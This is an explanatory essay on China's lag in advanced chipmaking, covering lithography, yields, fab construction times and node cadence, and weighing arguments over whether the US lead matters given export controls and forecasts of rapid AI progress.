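# China's semiconductor catch-up: does a gap of years matter over decades?

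## How advanced chips are made and how long each stage takes

China is one of the world's main makers of electronics, but its most advanced chips are several years behind those of the leading firms, which are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The Chinese government has tried to close this gap, most visibly since its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015. The US government has tried to preserve it with export controls, rules that ban the sale of chips, chipmaking machines or computing services to a country or require a license for it. Washington cut off the Chinese company Huawei from American technology in 2019 and extended its restrictions to China's whole chip industry in 2022 (Lee 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

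In the argument over these rules, some people hold that a gap that closes in years hardly matters over decades. Others reply that the gap may not close on schedule, or that the decisive events, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), may come first. The lag is how many years after the leader the follower reaches volume production of a comparable chip, while the closing time is the number of years from now until the lag reaches zero. A country can be five years behind and need fifteen years to catch up, because the leader keeps advancing. Both the lag and the closing time depend on how chips are made and how long each stage takes.

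### Printing a chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds billions of tiny electrical switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. A chip factory, or fab, builds many chips at once on a wafer, a thin silicon disc 300 millimetres across. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* describes hundreds of tightly controlled steps in which the fab lays down thin films, prints patterns on them, etches material away, implants ions, heats, cleans and polishes, then starts again on the next layer. Workers or machines then cut the wafer into chips, package them and test them.

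Engineers call each generation of chipmaking technology a process node and name it in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 2 nm. The names no longer measure any part of the chip. The next node from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, is A14, for 14 angstroms or 1.4 nm. If the names were lengths, the step from 2 nm to 1.4 nm would roughly double the number of transistors in a given area. TSMC put the gain at close to 20% in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Serious comparisons therefore use transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre. The leading edge is the most advanced node in volume production at a given date, currently TSMC's 2 nm.

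Lithography largely determines how small the features can be. A machine shines light through a mask, a stencil of one layer of the design, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light changes the coating where it lands, and an etching step then cuts the pattern into the material below. A textbook rule, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

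The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a machine can print in one exposure is k times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a factor that engineers can lower towards 0.25, but not below it in a single exposure. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for fine work use 193 nm light. Immersion DUV machines put a film of purified water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light with an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nm. The tightest wiring on a typical 7 nm chip has a half-pitch of about 20 nm, so one EUV exposure can print it but one immersion exposure cannot.

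Fabs without EUV get around the resolution limit with multipatterning, printing one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, engineers split a dense pattern over two masks, each with its lines twice as far apart. The fab prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps. Another version needs only one critical exposure. The fab prints widely spaced ridges, grows a thin film on both sides of each ridge, and etches the ridges away, leaving two fine lines for each ridge. Doing this twice gives four. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that multipatterning takes immersion machines down to the 7 nm node, and *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Chinese firms have pushed it towards the 5 nm class.

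Each additional pass adds another round of coating, exposure, etching, cleaning and measuring, and has to line up with the pattern already on the wafer. Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the tolerance between layers at about 3 nm in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. More passes mean more chances to miss that tolerance, and a misalignment can ruin the chip.

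Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It falls as chips get larger, so a process good enough for phone chips can be far from good enough for AI chips. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and yield equals e^(−D×A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. On a good process with D = 0.1, a phone processor of 1 square centimetre yields about 90%. The largest chip that a lithography machine can expose in one go measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 8.6 square centimetres, and big AI processors come close to that size. A chip of the maximum size yields about 42% on the same process. On an immature process with D = 0.5, the phone processor yields 61% and the largest chip 1.4%. Designers recover some of the loss by building in spare circuits and switching off the broken ones.

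An AI processor also needs fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that a packaging plant mounts right beside the processor so that data travels only a short distance. Data-centre builders measure compute, the total computing power available for training and running AI systems, by the electricity it draws. Patel estimated that one gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI chips, requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory.

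### Who does what

Few companies do all of this. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the processors that AI runs on but owns no fab. It sends its designs mainly to TSMC, a foundry, or company that makes chips for other firms. Intel designs chips and also runs fabs in the United States. Samsung does both in South Korea and shares the lead in memory with its Korean rival SK Hynix. McKinsey Global Institute counts three makers of leading-edge chips worldwide, and only two foundries, TSMC and Samsung, that produce them at scale.

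All chipmakers that use EUV machines buy them from one Dutch company, ASML. A machine costs $300 million to $400 million, and according to Patel, ASML can make about 70 a year. Inside the machine, a laser strikes droplets of molten tin, which give off EUV light, and a series of near-perfect mirrors directs that light to the wafer. The light source comes from San Diego, another large module from Connecticut, and the mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. AI Futures Project estimates that ASML has 5,100 suppliers and that one EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts.

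The US lead in chips depends on a supply chain that runs through US allies and partners. American firms took 46% of the world's chip-design revenue in 2021, by Lee's figures, but design needs no factory. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs* reports that more than 90% of TSMC's capacity and 87% of its employees are in Taiwan. TSMC now plans to invest a total of $265 billion in Arizona, but its second fab there won't start volume production until 2027. The US also cannot cut China off from chipmaking technology alone. To keep EUV machines out of China in 2019, it had to press the Dutch government to block the sale. The lead therefore depends on continued cooperation from the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese governments, and on TSMC's factories in Taiwan continuing to run.

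China has a smaller version of the same division of labour. Huawei designs chips and SMIC, the country's leading foundry, makes them. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory used in HBM, and YMTC makes flash memory for storage. But this supply chain still depends on the foreign one. As of March 2026, Patel said, all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity used DUV machines from ASML. Lee cites reports that Chinese firms have since begun mass production of their own immersion machines, but that doesn't show that a fab equipped with them can achieve good yields.

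### The clocks of the industry

The shortest of these periods is cycle time, the time a wafer takes to pass through the fab. SemiAnalysis' 2021 article *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put it at about three months on TSMC's 5 nm process and much longer on 3 nm, which has many more steps. The wait was long enough to affect when TSMC recorded revenue. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that 3 nm production would begin in the second half of 2022 but that revenue would follow only in the first quarter of 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*.

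Multipatterning lengthens the cycle. Patel counts about 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm wafer, 20 of them EUV. If the wafer took only three months, that would be about 1.3 days per layer, much of it spent in queues between machines. A fab without EUV that replaced each of the 20 EUV exposures with three immersion passes would add 40 rounds, or about 50 days at the same pace. This is a rough estimate, because nobody makes 3 nm chips this way and the true figure would depend on how many machines the fab had to spare.

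I should not leave out the slower effect, which is on learning.

Engineers who change a step must wait for the wafers to be finished before they know whether yield has improved. A fab can complete four such rounds in sequence each year with a three-month cycle, but barely more than two with a five-month cycle. Fabs partly make up for this by running experiments in parallel and moving small batches ahead of the queue. The Japanese newcomer Rapidus has based its business plan on speed. Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra fast cycle time at 2nm* reports that the company promises to finish urgent batches in 15 days.

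Building a fab takes years, and published figures differ because they cover different parts of the process. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) gives the average time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built from 1990 to 2020, excluding the time for permits. McKinsey Global Institute gives more recent figures measured in much the same way. The trade magazine *Semiconductor Digest* quotes a fab builder who counted from permits and design to the first wafers.

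| Place | VerWey, construction to production | McKinsey Global Institute, construction to first production | Semiconductor Digest, permits and design to first wafers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 584 days | | |
| South Korea | 620 days | | |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 12–16 months | about 20 months (one very large fab) |
| China | 701 days | 12–16 months | |
| United States | 736 days (all the Americas) | about 24 months | 38 months |
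| Europe | 690 days (with the Middle East) | about 24 months | 34 months |

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. VerWey cautions that foreign firms such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of the large advanced fabs in China. Even so, slow construction is clearly not holding China back.

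Leading-edge fabs take longer. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said building one takes two to three years and bringing it to full output takes another one to two. Besides the building itself, a large modern fab has some 2,000 machines with more than 50,000 connections for power, gases, water and chemicals, according to Semiconductor Digest. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but does not expect volume production there until more than a year later.

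New nodes arrive every two to three years, and the interval has been growing. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, at 5 nm in 2020, at 3 nm in late 2022 and at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025. It plans A14 for 2028. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, so a company that launches a node every three years must start preparing each one before the previous one is finished.

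Customers design their chips during the same years. According to a transcript on the industry site SemiWiki, TSMC told investors in January 2026 that it now works with customers at least two to three years ahead. By July 2026 some customers had begun handing over finished A14 designs, about two years before volume production. Foundries also work on yield during this period. They usually start risk production, running wafers before the process is fully proven, about a year before volume production. TSMC reported A14 yields near 90% in mid-2026, but on a 256-megabit memory test chip, which is much easier to make than a large processor.

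Even after launch, a node takes years to make up most of output. Two quarters after its launch, 2 nm accounted for 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue. Zheng (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that 2 nm had reached 8% by the third quarter of 2026, when 3 nm accounted for 33%, 5 nm for 28% and 7 nm, by then eight years old, still for 10%.

Lithography takes the longest to develop. AI Futures Project counts 23 years from the founding of the American-led EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first commercial 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. For DUV, it counts 27 to 30 years from the early tools to 7 nm production. A follower that knows which route worked may need less time.

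### From a decision to a running data centre

Suppose a company like TSMC, with a working 3 nm process and access to all the machines, decides today to build another 3 nm fab for AI chips. The stages look like this.

| Stage | Time | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing the chip with the foundry | 2–3 years | Runs alongside construction |
| Permits and plant design | a few months | Partly alongside construction |
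| Building and equipping the fab | 2–3 years | None; production waits for it |
| Ramping up output and yield | 1–2 years | None; starts once the machines run |
| One wafer's passage through the fab | 3–5 months (the upper figure is an assumption) | Falls within the ramp |
| Packaging with HBM, testing, building servers | about 2 months (an assumption) | Starts with the first finished wafers |
| Building the data centre | 8–12 months | Runs alongside the fab |

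The stages would take six to ten years if done one after another, but in practice they overlap. The first servers could run two and a half to three and a half years after the decision, and the fab would reach full output after three to five years. The data centre adds no time if its owner starts it in time to be ready for the chips. Patel notes that Amazon has built one in eight months. A decision at the start of 2027 would yield the first servers between mid-2029 and mid-2030, and full chip output between 2030 and 2032.

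A fab the size of McKinsey's model plant, which makes 400,000 wafers a year, would produce enough 3 nm silicon for about seven gigawatts of Rubin-class chips a year, if there were also enough memory plants to supply those chips.

Expanding production at an existing site can be faster than this. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC announced an additional 3 nm fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan in October 2026 and expects volume production in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years, although TSMC may have decided to build the fab well before announcing it, and Tainan already has 3 nm lines and people who know how to run them. TSMC is also converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work, which needs no new building. A company without a proven process faces the five to seven years that a new node takes, and one that cannot buy the machines has to wait for somebody to develop them.

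A follower can therefore use money to do more work in parallel much more easily than to speed the work up. If SMIC started on a new node in 2027 and took five to seven years, as TSMC does, it would reach volume production between 2032 and 2034. By then TSMC, at its present pace, would have launched A14 and probably one or two later nodes. To shorten its lag, a follower has to repeatedly bring out comparable nodes faster than the leader does. McKinsey Global Institute notes that a late entrant is also at an economic disadvantage, because it competes with fabs that have already earned the early profits on a node, raised their yields and written off much of their equipment. State support can offset that disadvantage, and China's reportedly includes tax rebates, cheap land and loans, and power rebates of up to 50% for customers who buy Chinese chips.

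Even TSMC, the industry leader, cannot meet a surge in demand for AI chips faster than it can build fabs, and in April 2026 Wei expected supply to stay very tight. The chips that reach data centres this year come largely from fabs that companies approved in the early 2020s, before the present AI boom. China's output also depends on earlier investment: its firms imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by AI Futures Project's count, and many of the chips they make now depend on those purchases. If a Chinese fab broke ground in mid-2026, took the 12 to 16 months to build that McKinsey gives, and ramped up as quickly as TSMC's fabs do, it would reach full output between mid-2028 and late 2029.

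## The view that a few years are negligible over decades

Dates such as 2029 or 2034 seem distant to a company planning its next chip, but not to someone comparing two countries over thirty years. People who call the chipmaking lead negligible for this reason rarely set out every step. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. China's lag in making advanced chips is only a few years.
2. The lag will reach zero within years, or within a decade or so.
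3. Nothing irreversible will happen before then, such as one country gaining a permanent advantage from AI.
4. Decades are the right period over which to judge the matter.
5. So the lead amounts to a delay, with little lasting effect.

Each step of this argument has defenders. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disputes the remark in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* addresses how long the gap will take to close. It describes a Chinese plan that some observers call "fast follow", in which China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. Meanwhile, China hopes that smuggled chips and stolen technology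 will keep its AI models one or two years behind American ones rather than four or five. In Washington, Wessner (2026) defends the conclusion in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but "cannot secure lasting U.S. leadership". He would keep targeted restrictions and pair them with sustained investment in American innovation.

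People reach this conclusion for different reasons. Some expect China to catch up. Others expect it to stay behind but manage well enough anyway. Still others think the contest depends on how widely a country uses AI, whoever makes the chips.

### What the fraction measures

The simplest argument that the lead is negligible compares its length with the whole period. If the leader has a certain chip today and the follower can make an equal one in five years, the follower goes without it for five of the next thirty years, or one-sixth of the time. Over fifty years, the share falls to one-tenth.

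That fraction, one-sixth, describes a single chip. It is the same whether or not the lag ever closes, since a follower that stays five years behind for good also waits five years for each new generation. The time the follower spends behind the leading edge depends on how long the lag takes to close. If a five-year lag shrinks steadily to zero over fifteen years, the fraction is still one-sixth, but the follower trails for half of the thirty years, and its average lag over the whole period is 1.25 years.

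The fraction also treats every year as worth the same and doesn't measure what a country loses by waiting. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to annual growth in any country that uses it widely, and one of two otherwise identical countries starts five years late. Its output ends up about 5% below the other's and is still 5% below in year thirty, because by then both are growing at the same rate. If AI adds five points a year, the shortfall is about a fifth. However long the horizon, the late starter has to grow faster than the leader to close the gap. It's reasonable to call 5% negligible in a contest between great powers, but much harder to say that of a fifth.

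### The gap will vanish

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supports the expectation that China will catch up. It mainly measures the progress of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, but it also calculates how far US rules held back the chips that China could buy. The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Under the 2025 rules, the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the rating of the best one Nvidia could export to China. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved customers buy a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the sales, and the ratio fell to 3.54.

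Del Sozzo and colleagues see "little current or historical evidence" that a gap of this kind will last long. A ban gives companies in the restricted country a strong reason to build substitutes and get more out of the hardware they have. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, a version of an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market with slower data links, and rewrote its software to work around them. Chinese memory makers already produce HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, and planned to ship its successor by 2026. The best Chinese AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, is only slightly weaker than Nvidia's H200. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite Britain, whose ban on exporting textile machinery did not keep the machines from its American and continental rivals. They think a country that wants to stay ahead does better to keep investing at the frontier.

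The paper cites economic historians for the historical claim, not the group's own data, which cover Nvidia's products and stop in 2025. It doesn't specify how many years "long" means. Its ratios also describe what China is allowed to buy, which is why a single decision in Washington was able to cut the gap by a factor of almost seven. That decision did not change the lag in what China can make. The paper's manufacturing figures point the other way. Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, and the forecast the paper cites has the share falling to 2.2% in 2027.

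This version of the view depends on when the gap closes, and at least one early forecast put that date too soon. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a chip that SMIC had probably made at 7 nm. Soon afterward, ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* put China "perhaps a year or two" from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. In 2026 Del Sozzo and colleagues still placed the Ascend 910C below Nvidia's top designs. On a horizon of decades, though, the gap could close ten years later than forecast and the conclusion would still hold, provided that nothing decisive happens in those ten years.

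### The gap will stay but not matter

In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (*Fortune*, 2025), Rakesh Kumar, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois, starts from the claim that "advanced AI chips simply reduce the cost of AI". If one chip does the work of two weaker ones, a developer with the weaker type can buy twice as many. The developer pays more for chips and electricity but ends up with the same AI. Kumar's argument does not depend on China catching up, although he thinks it might.

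Kumar then lists ways China can recover the extra cost. Better software reduces the number of chips a model needs, and by publishing its models openly China can draw on the best software from elsewhere. Chips are only part of the cost of AI, and China has an advantage in other parts, including engineering, data, energy and infrastructure. It is also good at packaging and connecting chips, and Kumar rates Huawei's newest clusters above any Nvidia system even though their individual chips are weaker. China is adding electricity much faster than the United States, so it can more easily power inefficient machines. If electricity costs a quarter as much, a chip that uses four times as much of it for the same work costs no more to run, leaving aside the price of the extra chips. Many uses of AI, such as medical imaging, facial recognition and robotics, can run on simple models and on chips that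 China already makes.

Kumar also argues that the controls have hurt the United States. American firms lost one of their largest potential markets, China retaliated, and the controls made chips a matter of national pride in China and set off a wave of investment in a Chinese supply chain. He doubts that American firms will win the market back even if Washington lifts the controls. If he is right, the controls are speeding up the Chinese catch-up they were meant to prevent.

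The weakness in this reasoning is that a rich country can pay double for computing power only if somebody makes enough of the inferior chips for it to buy. Huawei had about a twentieth of Nvidia's capacity in 2025, so money alone would not have been enough that year. This version of the view doesn't require China to reach the leading edge, but it does require China to produce inferior chips in very large numbers, which means good yields and plenty of memory. Kumar's other claim, that the benefits of the largest models were flattening out, dates from December 2025. AI systems improved rapidly in 2026, and the demand for chips has grown with them.

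Some in China also accept a permanent gap. Farquharson, in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, summarises a Chinese argument that the country's "original innovation" inevitably lags behind America's because China lacks a tradition of pursuing knowledge for its own sake. The recommended aim is approximate parity, which means keeping pace in the most urgent areas without trying to crush the opponent. Anyone who takes this position has to show that the lag will stay small, even if it never closes, and that a small lag in AI cannot turn into a large difference in power.

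### Use matters more than who makes the chips

The best argument for judging by decades comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *China vs. USA*, a 2026 interview in the South China Morning Post, he says many people in US national security circles imagine the AI race as a sprint, in which the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the board) wins a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage within a few years. Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" that "happens over decades, with no obvious finish line". He develops a national strategy for the marathon in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*.

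Ding reasons from the history of general-purpose technologies, which spread through a whole economy. His main example is electricity, which boosted US productivity four decades after the first electric dynamo because other inventions, such as steam turbines, had to come first. The Soviet Union was also a leader in electrical innovation, but the United States had spread the technology furthest by 1970. Ding therefore puts less weight on famous laboratories than on what he calls diffusion capacity, a country's ability to get new technology into small and medium-sized businesses in places like Iowa or the inland Chinese province of Qinghai. The resulting long-run economic growth then supports military and diplomatic power. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) likewise describes AI as a long-term effort across a whole society, and argues that the country with the most advanced models will not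 necessarily gain the most from them.

None of this depends on China's lag being short. A country could import its chips, or rent time on them, and still win a long competition of this kind. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that US controls did not stop ordinary Chinese users from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. More generally, a control on a very profitable good works somewhat like a tax, raising the price and encouraging smuggling without ending the trade. Those who put use first expect computing power to go, over the years, to whoever can earn the most with it.

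Ding's view depends on AI behaving like electricity, meaning that its gains come slowly and require many complementary changes, and that being first brings no lasting advantage. The follower also needs enough computing power to run AI throughout its economy, so who owns the chips still matters, though less. Ding's view doesn't give Americans a reason to relax, because he thinks the Trump administration has done more to damage the country's ability to spread AI than to improve it.

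### The condition all versions share

The view that a few years are negligible over decades fails if one side gains an irreversible advantage from AI while it is ahead, whether the gap closes, persists or matters less than use of the technology. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the controls' effectiveness depends above all on whether transformative AI arrives within two to three years or takes a decade or more.

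Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) applies this to policy. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that decisions on chip controls depend largely on whether AI is heading for superintelligence, meaning systems that substantially surpass people at all cognitive tasks, or for a long plateau. If superintelligence is achievable, they wrote, others could not copy it quickly, and the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the supply chain. Brookings agrees that a blockade might have made sense if it held China back for the few years American firms needed to reach superintelligence first.

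But Brookings argues that the condition no longer holds, because "AI scaling seems to have hit a wall". It describes the leading models as close to interchangeable, and notes that the Chinese company Zhipu used only Chinese chips to build GLM-5, a model with similar coding ability. If so, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market for little gain. Brookings prefers the looser H200 policy, which caps sales to China at half the volume sold to US customers and requires checks against military use.

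This judgement about AI progress dates from February 2026 and is now out of date. Models kept improving quickly through the rest of the year. By December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, as central to the debate over US controls. Rapid progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, but it removes the main reason Brookings gave for thinking that it isn't. Brookings's reasoning still holds, but with its condition reversed it supports the strict controls that Brookings wanted to loosen.

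One argument for this view is meant to hold whether decisive AI arrives soon or not. If it arrives within a few years, policies on where chips are made will come too late, since a fab approved in 2027 will not reach full output before 2030. If AI instead adds a few percentage points a year to growth, the models will spread around the world long before the difference gives anyone a decisive advantage, and the countries that use them best will gain most. In both cases, subsidies for domestic fabs and efforts to hold back foreign ones change little. The argument is stronger against policies on chip production than against rules on chip sales, which can affect who has computing power within about two years. Critics reply that decisive AI may arrive in between, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, after today's decisions on chips and chipmaking machines have taken effect.

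## The replies: the gap may last, or the critical years may come first

Some critics deny step 2, that China's lag will reach zero within a decade or so. Others accept that it might, but deny step 3, that nothing irreversible will happen first. A third group says nobody can judge the argument without dates, because its conclusion depends on whether decisive AI arrives before China's chip industry can supply itself.

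### The leader keeps moving

Suppose a country is L years behind, and in each calendar year it covers ground that took the leader s years. Its lag shrinks by s − 1 years every year, so:

closing time = L ÷ (s − 1)

If the lag is five years, a follower that does in two years what took the leader three (s = 1.5) needs ten years to catch up. With s = 1.2 it needs 25 years, and with s = 1 it never catches up. Even at s = 1.5, the follower takes three years and four months to reach today's leading edge, and by then the leader is still three years and four months ahead.

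In chipmaking, s changes over time, because a firm can advance quickly while it can buy the machines it needs and then stop when it can't. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, controls on chipmaking equipment have left SMIC stuck at 7 nm. While a foundry stays at one node, its s is zero and its lag grows by a year every year. China probably needs its own EUV machines to get far beyond 7 nm at a reasonable cost. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects it to have working ones by 2030 but not to be making many of them by then.

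The Council on Foreign Relations also compared how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia can produce. It made generous assumptions about Huawei's output: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's total would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, almost the same decline as in the forecast that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite. Because Huawei would be making five times as many chips, this decline implies that Nvidia's output of computing power grows about twelvefold in two years. That growth is a forecast, and it depends on Nvidia getting enough room in TSMC's crowded fabs. But even if Nvidia's output grew only half as much, Huawei's total would be about 4% of Nvidia's.

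These figures measure output, which can fall further behind even when the lag in years stays the same. David Feith, a former State Department official, compares the chips themselves. He estimates that Nvidia's best chip is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's newest chip when he wrote, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

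The leader may slow down, though. TSMC's nodes are arriving further apart, and the next one is expected to bring only a modest gain in density, so being one node behind matters less than it used to. AI chips also improve in ways that depend little on the node. Patel says that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations share a process node, yet Blackwell runs some large models about 20 times better, mostly because of faster connections between chips. Followers can make gains like this without better lithography, and Huawei has made some by putting two chips in one package. Patel replies that the leader can do the same with better chips.

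China may also take a different route. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, warns against assuming that it has to follow the leader's path. The Chinese carmaker BYD leads in electric cars without having mastered the combustion engine, and Huawei grew by backing internet telephony while older rivals sold conventional switches. China could try chips modelled on the brain, materials other than silicon, or AI methods that need less computing power. Harithas also recalls that in the 1980s, when many engineers thought printing chips with light was near its limit, IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-rays. The example shows how badly experts can misjudge a technology's path, but the established method won. Harithas acknowledges that China may also bet on the wrong things.

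### The critical years may come first

Someone who expects China to catch up in the 2030s can still think the current lead will be decisive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" very likely falls within those same years. He fears a runaway advantage, because each generation of AI can help design the next and whoever is ahead when that begins may be hard to catch. On this view, if the outcome is settled in 2028, it makes little difference whether China catches up in 2033 or 2038.

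The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked out this reply in the most detail. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Many readers thought the scenario underrated China, and the group answered in *Why America Wins* that "it all comes down to compute". It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and it expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with smuggling and growing Chinese production. In 2025 Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies and paying about 60% more for the same computing power. On those numbers, American companies were buying roughly six times as much computing power.

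Yet the scenario puts Chinese AI only three to six months behind, because models are trained by individual projects rather than whole countries. Google, probably the American company with the most computing power, had about 15% of the world's total, and DeepSeek barely 1%. The AI Futures Project assumed that Beijing would start pooling chips in 2026 and give one national effort 10% of the world's total, while the leading American company would have 15–20%. The American lead would then be 1.5 to two to one between the leading projects, compared with five to one between the countries. The group considered this cautious, since it also assumed that the United States would keep enforcing its controls badly and would hardly pool its own chips.

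China's larger population could in principle compensate. In the group's model, an AI company's research workforce grows a thousandfold, with each new worker as good as the best human researchers, yet progress speeds up only 25 times. The group says a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times is tiny by comparison. Its numbers don't quite support this. If speed grows as a fixed power of the workforce, those figures imply that a fourfold increase in workforce almost doubles the speed. That would roughly match the leading American project's advantage in computing power over the leading Chinese one. The reply works better once AI systems do most of the research, because the number of AI researchers then depends on chips.

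The AI Futures Project expects the critical period in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC would still be catching up. If enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, it thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking machines and their parts, could delay Chinese chip independence until the late 2030s. Independence means making enough good chips without foreign suppliers, which China could do while still behind the leading edge. With weak enforcement, the group expects America's lead in AI to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. It therefore partly accepts that the gap will close soon, but still rejects the conclusion that the lead doesn't matter.

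Harithas also measures the contest in computing power, but expects the advantage to matter later. He estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, against China's 4.6 million, excluding smuggled ones. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons but not as many as its rival. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and the largest American training clusters had about 100,000 when he wrote. By concentrating its chips, China could match those clusters and perhaps build one several times larger. By 2030 a single frontier model may need millions of chips, and he thinks a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips will then no longer be enough. He reports that strategic planners expect the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "usher in the hundred-year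 dynasty", but he does not try to prove them right.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two possible versions of that year. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so Chinese labs gain abilities released in 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has done little and Chinese models are a few months behind or level. Chinese chipmaking is weak in both versions, which differ in whether Chinese companies can smuggle American chips, rent them in data centres abroad, or train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. A long lag in chipmaking therefore gives the United States a long lead in AI only if China can't get American computing power or copy American models. The US Commerce Department moved against foreign rentals in November 2026, Rhodium Group reports.

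Anthropic argues that a lead in computing power compounds. More chips allow more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and better AI then helps with the next round of research. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain from such controls, much as Nvidia would gain from looser ones. Its essay also plays down the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest, so its view is closer to Ding's marathon than the talk of locking in a lead suggests.

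A lead can be worth having even if it is temporary. Anthropic thinks that when rivals are level, companies rush out models without enough testing and governments hesitate to regulate. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei urged the AI industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Rhodium Group explains that the two requests are connected, because if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need slowing, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. A lead of one or two years would then be worth having just for the time it gives to be careful.

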